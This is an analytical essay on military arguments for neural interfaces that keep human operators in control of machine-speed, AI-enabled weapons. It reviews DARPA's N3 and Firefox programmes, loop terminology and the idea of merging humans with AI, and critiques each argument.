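# Military Arguments for Neural Interfaces That Keep Humans in Control at Machine Speed

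## Machine-speed warfare, human control and the case for a neural link

A neural interface, or brain-computer interface (BCI), is a device that reads signals from the nervous system to operate a machine, writes signals into the nervous system, or does both. Researchers have worked on such devices since at least the early 1970s, mostly for medicine. In clinical trials, people with paralysis have used them to grasp objects with robotic arms, and people who cannot speak have used them to communicate, according to *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a technology assessment by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

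Some defence researchers and officers want similar devices for healthy soldiers. They expect fighting with AI, drones and cyber weapons to move too fast for a person using a screen and joystick, and they think a direct link between brain and machine could keep that person in charge. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Studies Weapons That Can Read Users’ Mind* set out most of this argument in a 2017 report from a technology conference. James Christensen of the Air Force Research Laboratory argued there that the decision cycle would be so fast that autonomous systems would have to respond to an operator's intentions as much as to hand movements. The reporter took this to mean that the Pentagon would not need to slow the AI down if it could speed up human orders. Al Emondi of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made much the same argument in *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine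 Interfaces* (DARPA, 2019).

### Machine speed and the loop

Machine speed is a pace set by computers that is too fast for a person to perceive, decide and act on each step. An airbag, for example, inflates before the driver knows there has been a crash.

A single car can place its driver in each of the three positions a person may hold towards an automatic system. The driver is in the loop when the car proposes a lane change and waits for approval, as some cars do. The driver is on the loop when the car keeps its own speed and distance while the driver watches with a foot near the brake. The driver is out of the loop when the airbag inflates, because nobody approves or supervises it.

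The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's definitions for weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target a person picked. With a human on the loop, the weapon can pick targets, but an operator can monitor and halt it. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, works roughly this way. According to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US policy group ARI, Aegis goes from detection to engagement in seconds, and supervisors can step in or override it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets once someone has switched it on.

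These labels describe the operator's role, not how sophisticated the weapon is. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons could already run fully autonomously, but armed forces field them as semi-autonomous solely because of doctrine and policy.

Of all forms of fighting, missile defence has the best claim to have reached machine speed. In a foreword to *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025), the historian Lawrence Freedman writes that only a machine can work out an incoming missile's path and the available interceptors quickly enough. Cyber operations are moving the same way. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief from May 2026 cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed exploitation fell below a year around 2021, below a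 month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. A day is still plenty of time for one person to think about one flaw, but not for a team to think about hundreds.

Evidence from the air war is more mixed than the rhetoric about machine-speed warfare suggests. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets, with help from AI, in the first 24 hours of its 2026 operation against Iran. That averages about one target every 86 seconds across an entire force, which is very fast for staff work but not obviously too fast for human perception. The article also describes a report that Ukrainian forces used ten drones to find and attack targets with no human in the loop. The drones acted alone because they had lost their communications link, not because of the speed of combat,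 so a faster connection between a pilot's brain and a control station would not have helped.

### The OODA loop

Officers usually discuss tempo in terms of the OODA loop, a model that US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed in the 1970s. It describes combat decisions as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot observes an aircraft, orients by working out what it is and what it is likely to do, decides to turn, and turns. The turn changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. A side that completes the cycle faster can leave its opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists.

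People often reduce Boyd's loop to the slogan that the shorter loop always wins, which INFORMS (2010), the operations-research society, calls an over-simplification that Boyd would have hated. The slogan is most misleading about orientation, because a commander who has misread the situation gains nothing by acting on the misreading sooner. Johnson (2022) applies this point to military AI in general, arguing that it cannot reliably complement people, let alone replace them, in understanding the strategic environment. Others think the human share of the loop will shrink regardless. In a 2017 passage quoted by the American Security Project, the retired general John Allen and the technology founder Amir Husain defined "hyperwar" as conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the loop.

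### Reading from the brain and writing to it

A neural interface reads from the brain by recording activity while the user imagines or attends to something. Software then matches the recorded pattern to a command, such as moving a drone upwards. Everyone's signals differ, so engineers have to calibrate the software to each user. An interface writes to the brain by stimulating its tissue. Anna Gielas, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge who writes on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, gives the example of a prosthetic arm that stimulates the brain's touch area so the wearer can feel how hard the hand is gripping.

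The military argument depends heavily on the choice of sensor. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It needs no surgery, and a soldier could put it on like a hat. But skin and skull weaken and scatter the signal, and according to DARPA's programme summary, *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*, EEG lacks the precision, resolution and portability that demanding work in real settings requires. Movement makes this worse. Dolan explains in *Scientists created a Doctor Octopus-inspired brain interface for controlling robotic arms* that when a person imagines one motion while performing another, the two produce overlapping activity that is hard to separate with scalp sensors.

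The delay in EEG comes more from waiting for a usable pattern than from the electrodes. One popular signal, the P300, is a response to something rare and relevant, and Dolan says it appears roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the stimulus. The software then has to recognise it. NeuroDoctrine, a Manchester startup that flew three small drones from an EEG headband in September 2026, advertises a delay under 300 milliseconds. The company has published no test data for that figure, according to Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026). NeuroDoctrine's founder says calibration takes about six hours per person.

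Optical methods shine light into the head and measure what comes back, also without surgery. Many of them track blood flow and oxygen, which change only some seconds after neurons fire, so better optics can't remove the delay. A Yale experiment illustrates the pace, though it tracked blood flow with an MRI scanner rather than light. UA.News' *Yale study participants learned to control a game with their thoughts* reports that the system received one brain scan every two seconds, which was enough to steer a character through a video game. In a newer optical approach that doesn't rely on blood flow, a DARPA-funded Johns Hopkins team set out to measure tiny changes in the path of light through neural tissue as the neurons work. DARPA set a target for its nonsurgical devices, optical and otherwise, of reading and writing 16 separate channels in a 16-cubic-millimetre volume of brain within 50 milliseconds.

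GAO reports that people with electrodes in or on the brain control devices faster and more precisely than users of wearables, because the electrodes measure signals directly. Implants require surgery or, in one design, a device that doctors thread through a vein in the neck. GAO's earlier *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) lists infection and rejection among the risks. Those risks have so far confined implant trials to people with severe disabilities. DARPA (2018) called invasive techniques inappropriate for able-bodied people, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA eyes new neural interfaces to connect warfighters hands-free* (2018) gave the burden of surgery as the reason the agency sought an alternative. For now, then, no military can reasonably ask healthy soldiers to accept the kind of interface with the strongest record of fast control.

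### Where the time goes in a human response

Imagine an operator who sees a radar track turn towards a ship and must press a key to launch an interceptor. The response has five stages. The operator perceives the turn, decides that it is a threat worth shooting at, prepares a movement of the hand, and moves it. Then the machine reacts: the launcher fires and the interceptor flies. The total time is

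T = perceiving + deciding + preparing + moving + machine reaction.

A neural interface can plainly remove the moving stage, since no finger has to travel anywhere. It can also cut into preparation if it picks up the brain activity that comes before a movement. In exchange it adds a stage of its own, the time needed to detect and decode the signal. The gain is therefore

time saved = (preparing + moving that the interface skips) − decoding.

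If decoding takes 300 milliseconds and the skipped stages took 250, the interface has made the operator slower.

The other stages are much harder to shorten. A device that writes to the brain might one day deliver information faster than eyes and ears do, but conveying a radar picture is far more complex than conveying the feel of a prosthetic hand's grip. A neural interface would not make the interceptor fly faster, and one that only transmits a finished decision does not shorten the time spent reaching it.

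Suppose, using invented round numbers, that perceiving takes 0.3 seconds, deciding 2, preparing to move 0.2, moving 0.3 and the machine's response 0.5, for a total of 3.3 seconds. A perfect interface with no decoding delay would save the half second spent preparing and moving, or 15 per cent of the total. The saving falls to about 2 per cent if the decision is hard and takes 20 seconds, and rises to 36 per cent if it is close to a reflex and takes a tenth of a second. On these assumptions, the interface saves the largest share of time when there is least to decide, which is a drawback in a tool meant to preserve human judgement.

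There are two replies to this. The first is that movement can take far longer than a key press. Gielas suggests that interfaces might save "critical milliseconds, or even seconds", though she gives no timings for the separate stages. A person who must redirect thirty drones one by one through menus might spend more time entering commands than thinking. The useful measure in that case is the information rate, the number of bits per second that the person can reliably send. An interface with a higher rate could help even if each signal arrived no sooner.

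The other reply is to read the signal earlier, which is what Christensen had in mind when he spoke of intent. A machine that responds to the beginnings of an intention, or to the brain's recognition of a target, does not have to wait for the person to finish deciding. This could save a lot of time, but the machine would be acting on something that is not yet a decision. Gielas notes that neural activity is sometimes ambiguous, and that a device could react to activity the soldier is not aware of.

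### The argument in six premises

The reasoning behind the military programmes rarely appears in one place with every step written out. Spelled out, it has six premises:

1. Tempo: some future fighting will run faster than people can manage with present controls.
2. Authority: people should still hold authority over the use of force in such fighting.
3. Bottleneck: what slows people down is mainly the link between brain and machine, not perceiving or deciding.
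4. Remedy: a neural interface can speed or widen that link enough to matter.
5. Preservation: what passes through the interface is still the person's own judgement.
6. Competition: rivals will adopt faster systems, so restraint by one side is too costly.

Proponents argue that armed forces should use neural interfaces to link people to their machines, so that people stay in control when fighting happens at machine speed.

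The case for a neural link needs both the tempo premise and the authority premise, because a screen and a joystick would do in a slower fight and the machine could be left to run if people did not need authority over it. Authority also has to mean that people make or stop particular decisions during the fight. A commander can instead exercise it beforehand, by deciding what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, and Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without requiring manual control. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, proposes a division of labour of this kind, in which AI takes the functions where speed matters, under human direction, and people keep judgement and responsibility. If that is enough authority, nobody needs a faster connection during the engagement.

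The bottleneck premise looks like the weakest of the set. The Cipher Brief's essay shares the concern about tempo but places the limit at the decision itself. AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to nearly nothing, but the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides. If that is right, a neural link that gets commands out of the brain faster would speed up a step that wasn't causing the delay. Even if slow hands are the problem, as they may well be for an operator with thirty drones, an EEG headset that confuses commands whenever the operator moves may be no better than a keyboard.

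Without the preservation premise, the interface could keep a human brain in the circuit while the human lost control. Something like this already happens without neural hardware. The Cipher Brief's essay cites reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli operators, under pressure to strike quickly, approved target lists from an AI system called Lavender without time to check them. An interface that sped up approval would only have produced unexamined approvals sooner. The preservation premise is also in tension with the bottleneck and remedy premises, because the more time an interface saves by catching a signal early, the less time the person has had to judge.

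The first five premises, if true, make neural interfaces a good idea for keeping control, and the competition premise makes them urgent because it rules out the easy alternative of building slower weapons. ARI's article considers a five-second minimum delay for autonomous systems and warns that it would become a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons without one. Frank Kendall, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, publicly worried that waiting for human permission would let unconstrained enemy AI win, and General Paul Selva called the problem the "Terminator Conundrum".

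Yet the competitive pressure that is meant to make the argument urgent can also undermine it. A rival that removes people from the loop altogether will be faster than any person with an implant, by orders of magnitude according to the Cipher Brief's essay. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, asks whether putting human decision-makers into machine-speed systems might damage how those systems work. Someone who cares only about keeping up with such a rival therefore has a reason to drop both the human and the neural interface. The authority premise has to rule out that choice, and competition is no reason to accept the premise.

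### The merger argument

The merger argument is the claim that humans can keep control of advanced AI only by joining their minds to it through neural interfaces. Outside the military, its best-known proponent is Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink.

The case for using neural interfaces to keep up with advanced AI may be the military argument applied more broadly. If "advanced AI" replaces "machine-speed weapons", the first five premises stay almost the same: AI will outpace people, people should stay in charge, a narrow connection holds them back, an interface can widen it, and the person who has the interface is still the one deciding. In both versions, the urgency comes from the sense that rivals will build the AI anyway.

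The merger argument presents merging with machines as the only option. Emondi made the weaker claim that new tools could help commanders stay involved, and he promised a headset that they would take off after the mission. General James Rainey, in the other foreword to *Human, Machine, War*, uses the phrase "human-machine convergence", which is closer to Musk's language. But he recommends handing work and risk to machines so that people are free to exercise judgement, which does not require a merger.

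Supporters of the merger argument have a possible answer to the bottleneck problem that isn't available for a device for sending commands. They can say that the aim is to speed up thinking itself, so that the deciding stage shrinks along with the rest. Speeding up thinking would require writing to the brain on a scale far beyond the touch signals of a prosthetic hand. The argument would also depend much more on the preservation premise, since part of the deciding would then take place in the machine.

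## DARPA's nonsurgical interface programme, 2018 to 2026

In May 2019 DARPA picked six teams to develop a brain interface that healthy service members could wear as a headset. DARPA quoted Al Emondi, the programme's manager, as saying at the time that unmanned systems, AI and cyber operations may together produce conflicts on timelines "too short for humans to effectively manage with current technology alone". He added that a nonsurgical interface could let mission commanders "remain meaningfully involved" in fast-moving operations.

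Emondi's statement includes the tempo premise, softened by "may". It also implies the bottleneck and remedy premises, because "with current technology alone" suggests that better equipment would solve the problem. The authority premise is less clear. A commander who approves every shot is meaningfully involved, but arguably so is one who watches a swarm and redirects it twice an hour. Emondi didn't specify how much involvement he meant, or what a commander should be able to stop.

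### The case DARPA made in 2018

DARPA had made a plainer case fourteen months earlier, when it launched the programme as Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, or N3. DARPA's *Nonsurgical Neural Interfaces Could Significantly Expand Use of Neurotechnology* (2018) is mostly about a gap in the technology. Implants gave precise signals but suited only patients, and the agency wanted that precision without surgery. Speed comes up late, among the possible uses, where DARPA suggested partnering people with computers "to keep pace with the anticipated speed and complexity of future military missions". Emondi talked about smart systems and working out what human-machine teaming would look like. Defense News' *DARPA wants to connect human brains and machines* (2018) assumed that future battlefields would require high levels of communication between brains and systems.

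The solicitation, HR001118S0029, followed a week later and was narrower still. According to HigherGov's *Next-Generation Non-Surgical Neurotechnology (N^3)* (2018), DARPA wanted a system that could record and stimulate with sub-millimetre detail, so that able-bodied soldiers could use neural interfaces too. In a long paraphrase of the solicitation, Military & Aerospace Electronics listed the benefits as better multitasking and easier interaction with autonomous systems, particularly future ones with AI.

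Keeping pace with a machine is a weaker aim than keeping control of it, because a person can keep up with a machine that is directing the work. DARPA could have got everything it asked for in 2018 without giving a commander any more say over a weapon. Emondi made his remark about commanders after the solicitation had set the programme's metrics, and none of the metrics in DARPA's public summary measures how well anyone stays in charge. He may well have had commanders in mind from the start, but his remark expresses a hope for the device, and no team had to show that the device fulfilled it.

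In *Mind Control of Machines Isn't Brain Surgery Any More*, an interview with the military communications association AFCEA, he gave examples of how the interface was supposed to help. In one, an operator indicates where a drone should go and leaves the manoeuvres to it, instead of telling it to climb five degrees and turn right. This would save time, but mostly because of the drone's autonomy, and the operator could give the same order by voice or by tapping a map.

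Emondi also described a decision aid that detects when its user is overloaded and then sends less data, or shifts some of it from sight to touch. This use is more relevant to the argument because it helps the user perceive, which a faster command link can't do. But software would then filter what the commander sees, and the commander couldn't weigh any information it withheld.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which led one of the six teams, stated the bottleneck premise most boldly. Its *Operating at the Speed of Thought* says that people who defend networks or command teams of drones are "often limited by conventional interfaces: their fingers, eyes and ears". The laboratory gave no measurements of the delay these interfaces cause.

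### Sixteen channels in 50 milliseconds

DARPA's target was 16 channels in 16 cubic millimetres of tissue within 50 milliseconds. Each channel is a separate connection to one small patch of tissue, and the whole volume equals a cube about 2.5 millimetres on a side. Several devices could work together to reach several parts of the brain.

Emondi told AFCEA that a device wholly outside the body had to single out one cubic millimetre per channel, so sixteen channels would exactly fill the 16-cubic-millimetre volume. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*, a cubic millimetre holds thousands of neurons, so even a device that met the target would pick up the combined activity of many neurons rather than signals from individual ones. Teams that put something into the body faced a much stricter target of "50 microns cubed", according to Emondi. If he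 meant a cube 50 microns on a side, 8,000 of them would fit into a cubic millimetre.

According to IEEE Spectrum, the 50 milliseconds are the time the device takes to read from brain cells and write back to them. The figure does not describe human reaction time. Emondi explained it by saying that a slower link would be like watching a film with the sound out of sync.

In the previous section's example, an operator sees a radar track turn towards a ship. The 50 milliseconds begin when the interface starts to pick up the relevant brain activity. If that activity is a decision to fire, the operator has already perceived the turn and made up their mind. The 50 milliseconds also exclude the time the launcher and interceptor take. Meeting the 50-millisecond target would therefore not shorten the time needed for perception, decision or machine reaction.

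With the same invented figures as before, the whole response took 3.3 seconds, including half a second to prepare and make the movement. An interface that replaced that half second with a 50-millisecond delay would save 0.45 seconds, or 14 per cent. One with a 300-millisecond delay, about what an EEG headset might need, would save 0.2 seconds, or 6 per cent, so DARPA was right to care about the difference. Even an interface with no delay would save only 15 per cent, barely more than the 50-millisecond device.

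The real delay could also be longer. Software usually recognises a command in a noisy signal more accurately when it has more of the signal to analyse, so a device that reads its channels in 50 milliseconds might need several readings to tell "left" from "right". Short delays matter most in continuous control, such as steering a robotic hand, feeling it touch a cup and correcting the grip, which is not much like deciding to open fire.

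For an operator controlling thirty drones, information rate would be a better measure than channel count, but DARPA's public summary gives no target for it. The number of commands a user can send per second can't be worked out from the sixteen channels alone, because it also depends on how distinct the signals are, how reliably the user can produce them and how often the software misreads them.

Emondi said the 50-millisecond limit had already ruled out MRI as a method, including functional MRI, which relies on slow changes in blood oxygen.

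According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the finished system had to decode brain signals to control a military application and send signals from that application back to the brain as sensory feedback. It also had to work with any military system connected to it. Proposers had to protect the connections between the brain, the device and the processing unit against spoofing, tampering and denial of service. This security requirement bears on the premise that the interface preserves human control, since an intruder who can forge the signal can issue orders in the commander's name.

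All this was to take four years. Krishnan Thyagarajan, who led one of the teams, told IEEE Spectrum that the timeline was aggressive but not impossible. Emondi expected people to use such a device first in command centres and in the converted shipping containers from which crews fly drones, long before a Navy SEAL wore one while coming ashore.

### How the six teams planned to get through the skull

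DARPA divided the teams by whether their systems put anything into the body. Four teams planned to work entirely from outside it. Rice University and Battelle, a research institute in Ohio, proposed what the agency called "minutely invasive" systems, in which a person swallows, inhales, absorbs or is injected with a material that helps transmit the signal. DARPA coined the term because "minimally invasive" medical procedures often still involve drilling a small hole in the skull.

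APL's method uses coherent light, whose waves keep a steady rhythm, so a detector can measure both the brightness of the returning light and its phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle. Brain tissue moves very slightly when neurons fire, which lengthens or shortens the light's path and shifts the phase. David Blodgett, the project's leader, argued that this signal should appear about as promptly as one from an implant, because it comes from the tissue's motion and not from the blood supply. The APL abstract *Optical Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Development* describes work on both blood-flow and tissue-motion signals, which differ in how deep they reach and how much detail they give.

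Carnegie Mellon University's team also wanted to read brain activity with light, but planned to steer the light with ultrasound. Sound waves squeeze and stretch tissue, which changes how it bends light, so the right pattern of sound can act as a temporary lens. To stimulate neurons, the team planned to cross electric fields inside the head. Neurons don't respond in simple proportion to a field, so two fields that are each too weak to do much alone can activate neurons where they overlap. The team hoped to tune the effect to particular types of cell.

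For reading, Rice planned to shine light through the head from many points and use the scattered light that came out to reconstruct where neurons were active. IEEE Spectrum reports that the team would first use a virus to give neurons genes for proteins that reveal when the cell is active. For writing, it planned a similar genetic change to make neurons respond to magnetic fields. This fits poorly with Emondi's picture of a soldier who puts the tool aside when the mission is over, because the soldier's neurons would still be altered after the headset came off.

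Teledyne Scientific, an industrial research company, chose to read the brain's magnetic fields. A firing neuron carries a small electric current, which produces a magnetic field, and the skull distorts magnetic fields far less than it distorts electrical signals. Teledyne's sensors, called optically pumped magnetometers, use a laser to line up atoms in a vapour and then detect how a magnetic field disturbs them. The Earth's field is many millions of times stronger than the brain's, so the sensors need careful shielding, which is awkward for anything a soldier has to carry. The team planned to send signals into the brain by focusing ultrasound on the neurons it wanted to influence.

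The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where Thyagarajan worked, took on only the task of writing to the brain. It planned to combine ultrasound with a magnetic field. Sound waves that vibrate conductive tissue inside a magnetic field generate a small electric current at that spot, much as a bicycle dynamo does by moving a magnet past a coil. The team hoped this would reach deeper than other methods.

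Battelle's idea was to inject particles called magnetoelectric nanotransducers into the bloodstream and pull them to the right part of the brain with a magnet. According to Battelle (2020), thousands of them fit across the width of a human hair. The particles turn a neuron's electrical signal into a magnetic one that a device outside the head can detect, and turn a magnetic signal from outside into an electrical one that the neuron responds to.

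### Results from animals and from people

DARPA split the work into a year of basic tests and two further phases of eighteen months each. Emondi told AFCEA that in the first year the teams would use living slices of brain from animals such as rats to show that they could record from neurons or stimulate them. Teams that succeeded would build complete devices and test them on live animals. They would test on human volunteers only in the last phase.

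Carnegie Mellon University's *Wearable system to sense and stimulate the brain* lists the university's grant as $19.48 million. According to IEEE Spectrum, another team reported $18 million. Battelle received $2 million for the first phase and expected scientists at the Air Force Research Laboratory to run human demonstrations before the project ended.

Battelle gave the clearest account of its progress by 2020. That December, it announced that it had reached the second phase after precisely reading from and writing to neurons in the first. A partner at the University of Miami described the achievement more carefully, as showing "the main physics": the particles converted energy between magnetic and electric forms and could activate neurons without contact. The next job was to make several channels work without faults, which suggests that the first version couldn't yet do so. The second phase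 would also concentrate on writing to neurons, and tests on people depended on a third. One of the more ambitious two-way projects was therefore halfway through its schedule and, in effect, still working on a component. Battelle published no figures for delay or error rate with the announcement.

Magnetics Magazine's *Magnetism Plays Key Roles in DARPA Research to Develop Brain-Machine Interface* reported that all six teams had won second-phase funding. That may be right, but the source is a trade magazine, and its list is identical to the original list of winners.

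APL's result is the most important of those the teams announced. In 2019 the laboratory had promised three increasingly difficult demonstrations, in which a person would control a prosthetic limb, then control a swarm of drones, and finally take part in a real cyber defence scenario. In 2024 it announced, in Johns Hopkins APL's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface*, evidence that the signal exists. The team lit neural tissue with a laser, recorded the scattered light with a special camera and computed how fast each part of the tissue was moving. The tissue rose and fell by tens of nanometres as neurons fired, a distance thousands of times smaller than the thickness of a sheet of paper. The researchers spent several years on tests to make sure that the movement was linked to the firing, and published the work in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*.

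Blodgett acknowledged that a noninvasive interface needs both a signal that reveals when and where neurons are active and a way to record that signal through a person's scalp and skull. The 2024 work addressed the first need. APL's announcement doesn't name the species whose tissue the team used, but it describes recording through a human head as a separate problem still to be solved, so the work doesn't count as a test of a human headset. No one used the signal to control anything, either. To let someone control a swarm of drones, the team would still have to detect the movement through bone on many channels, distinguish it from the other motions of a living head, and infer what the person wanted.

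Carnegie Mellon seems to have gone furthest towards human trials, though the evidence is second-hand. Geo News' *Pentagon's 'mind control' program EXPOSED* quotes an update that "the team has initiated testing on human subjects" in Phase 3. *DISTURBING*, a Substack post by lionessofjudah that reproduces a Daily Mail story, traces the quotation to a Carnegie Mellon release of July 2023. It says the release also praised SharpFocus, the team's technique for stimulating the brain precisely from outside. If this account is accurate, the team had begun testing some part of the system on people by mid-2023. The account gives no figures for how well it worked, and stimulating the brain is different from reading commands from it.

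The same group has since worked on medical uses. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Discover New Minimally Invasive Method for Deep Brain Stimulation* presents DeepFocus, which Pulkit Grover, leader of the university's N3 team, proposes for depression and post-traumatic stress. Durham (2019), in *Team Receives $19 Million from DARPA To Create Noninvasive Brain Interface*, had already listed epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease as targets for the N3 device.

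DARPA intended N3 to end with a demonstration in which a person would use a two-way system for a task relevant to defence, perhaps one involving drones or active cyber defence. This would have been the programme's first evidence on Emondi's claim about commanders, but there appears to be no public report that the demonstration took place.

### What "complete" means

DARPA's page on N3 is marked "This program is now complete", with a note that the agency keeps the text for reference and no longer maintains the page. The page describes the researchers' goals but reports no results. In 2026 several outlets found this notice and inferred much more from it than it supports.

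Geo News reported that a secret Pentagon programme for controlling weapons by thought had been exposed. The article says that DARPA "secretly" published a report, but its next sentence says that the agency declared the programme complete on its public website. It emphasises the lack of public information after 2023 and suggests that the armed forces may have already deployed the device, though it concedes that they may have abandoned it.

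N3 was public from the start. DARPA announced it in a press release, posted an open solicitation, invited companies to a briefing in Arlington and named all six winning teams, which issued their own press releases. Modern Diplomacy's *Pentagon’s Alleged “Mind Control” Program* reviewed this record in response to the online claims and concluded that N3 was public, high-risk research, with no credible public proof of a working link between soldiers' minds and weapons. It also criticises the phrase "mind control" for conflating decoding a command that someone means to give with taking over that person's thoughts.

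"Complete" here means that the programme's fixed term and funding ended, whether or not the device worked. DARPA's next programme makes a classified success hard to believe, though public documents can't rule one out. That programme began with a single-channel sensor, and DARPA would have had little reason to start there if N3 had produced a headset that read and wrote 16 channels.

### Firefox

DARPA published its first notice for that programme, Firefox, on 10 August 2026. It describes the problem much as it did in 2018. Implants can follow single neurons in real time, but they require surgery and may provoke an immune response that degrades them over the years. Existing noninvasive imaging relies on slow, indirect signs of neural activity, such as blood flow. Firefox is meant to avoid this trade-off by using light to detect the tiny movements of a neuron's membrane as the neuron fires.

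DARPA's *Proposer Day* (2026) claims that the agency has developed an optical system "capable of recording neural signals at cortical depth in humans". DARPA's *Firefox Proposers Day* (2026) specifies that an optical fibre resting on the scalp picked up a small population of neurons firing in the human cortex. The notice doesn't name the team, but the technique closely resembles APL's.

It works by interference. The instrument splits a beam of light in two, sends one part into the head and keeps the other as a reference. When the light from the head returns, the instrument recombines the two beams, and they reinforce or cancel each other depending on how their waves line up. If tissue moves by a distance *d*, the light travels that distance twice, in and out, so the phase shifts by

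phase shift = 4π*d* / wavelength,

ignoring the fact that light travels more slowly in tissue than in air. Firefox uses light with a wavelength of 1,310 nanometres. A movement of 30 nanometres therefore shifts the returning wave by about a twentieth of a cycle, which is small but measurable. The light also has a short coherence length, meaning that the beams interfere only if they have travelled almost exactly the same distance. By adjusting the reference path, the operator can choose the depth to listen to and ignore most of the light that bounces off the scalp and skull.

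This would be an advance on the work that APL announced in 2024, because it covers the step that Blodgett had left open. For now, the only direct support for it is DARPA's own statement. The agency's public Firefox pages cite no paper and don't include the number of participants, what they were doing, or how often the system mistook other movement for neural activity. The peer-reviewed work in *Scientific Reports* makes the claim more plausible because it supports the existence of the signal, but it can't replace data from human heads.

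Even if true, the claim is modest. DARPA says that current experimental models have only one channel and already produce more data than conventional digital computing can comfortably handle. Detecting that neurons have fired at one spot is also not enough to tell what a person intends, so a single channel might at best let a soldier operate an on/off switch.

Firefox will run for 36 months, in three one-year phases, and address two obstacles. One group of contractors will build scanners that sweep the beam across many points in the brain. Another will build analogue processors, which handle the light signal without first digitising all of it. An independent partner will test the parts and fit them into DARPA's existing optical system. The agency doesn't expect the contractors to experiment on animals or people, and it considers knowledge of neuroscience optional. If everything goes to plan,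 DARPA will have components for an interface and a good idea of whether someone could build one.

DARPA changed the targets within weeks. The original notice, summarised by HigherGov (2026) and quoted in The Sociable's *DARPA ‘Firefox’ to advance brain-computer interface speed, scale & performance* (2026), called for work towards an interface with 100 channels, a spatial resolution of 50 microns and a time resolution of 100 microseconds. The amended notice described the targets in words instead of numbers and moved the proposers' meeting from 1 to 21 September.

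| | N3 | Firefox, original notice | Firefox, amended notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Reading and writing | Reading | Reading |
| Channels | 16 | 100 | "High-channel", no figure |
| Detail in space | 1 cubic millimetre from outside the body; 50 microns with material inside it | 50 microns | Single neuron |
| Timing | 50 milliseconds to read and write | Resolution of 100 microseconds | Single neuron, no figure |

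The table's timing figures for N3 and Firefox measure different things, so they don't show that Firefox is meant to be 500 times faster. N3's 50 milliseconds was a delay, while Firefox's 100 microseconds is a resolution, the shortest interval at which the recording can tell two events apart. That is fine enough to trace the course of a neuron's electrical spike, which lasts about a thousandth of a second, but it doesn't indicate how soon the drone will turn.

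DARPA hasn't explained why it dropped the numbers. The amended text still refers to "target metrics", so the numbers may return in a full solicitation. The new wording isn't obviously easier to satisfy, because DARPA now wants a path to single-neuron detection. Blodgett said in 2019 that noninvasive techniques "may never achieve" this, and offered whole-brain coverage as compensation. DARPA (2026) listed only the proposers' meeting on its opportunity page at the end of August, and no request for proposals seems to have followed by early October.

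Firefox also leaves out writing to the brain. That removes a good deal of risk, but also the half of N3 that might have sped up perception, for instance by letting a network's defender feel an intrusion. A device that only reads from the brain can replace hand controls. It could still signal to a decision aid that its user is overloaded, as Emondi imagined, but the aid would have to reach that user through the ordinary senses.

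The public Firefox documents don't repeat his argument about human control or mention commanders, the pace of conflict, AI or rivals. They justify the work entirely by the wish for precise signals without surgery. Not much can be concluded from this omission, since a call for experts in lasers and beam steering doesn't have to include a theory of command, and DARPA may bring the theory back when it has a device that someone can wear. But the agency evidently didn't need the argument to justify spending more on the technology. The Sociable, looking for a military purpose, could point only to the name, which it thought might allude to the 1982 Clint Eastwood film about a fighter jet whose pilot fires missiles by thinking.

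## A 2017 naval essay that proposes merging with AI to keep control of it

Almost two years before Emondi spoke of keeping commanders involved, an essay in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, made a much bolder case. "Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Game Changers", from August 2017, argues that neural interfaces may "tame the technological beast" by letting the Pentagon use machine intelligence while limiting the danger that lethal autonomous weapons pose to humanity. The author expects people to enter a symbiosis with computers, and cites Elon Musk for the idea that people who merge with machines are less likely to become their slaves.

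The Institute is a private association, and the essay is one author's opinion, not Navy or Pentagon policy. It calls for the Pentagon to spend more on the technology.

### A faster pilot

The essay starts from Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Its author thinks that people do the first three well but are "output constrained", meaning that they take a second or more to turn a decision into movement. Touch screens and joysticks add to the delay, because a pilot who has chosen a manoeuvre must still enter a complicated series of commands.

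With an interface, the pilot would see through the aircraft's infrared sensor as if through a third eye. AI would combine the incoming data and predict the likely result of each possible action. The pilot would choose an action, the interface would detect that choice in the cortex, and the aircraft would begin to turn before the signal to move reached the pilot's fingers.

Only the last of these steps deals with output. The others give the pilot new senses and hand much of the orienting to AI, although the author has just said that people orient well. The proposal therefore goes far beyond the problem the author identifies, and it makes more sense if people are slow at every stage of the loop.

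The essay's case for the human brain is also out of date. It argues that the brain still outperforms computers because it has more neurons than they have transistors, and because AI can't interpret a children's storybook. Language models now handle much harder texts. The moral case for leaving decisions to people doesn't depend on how well AI reads, but the essay also assumed that the person would think better than the machine.

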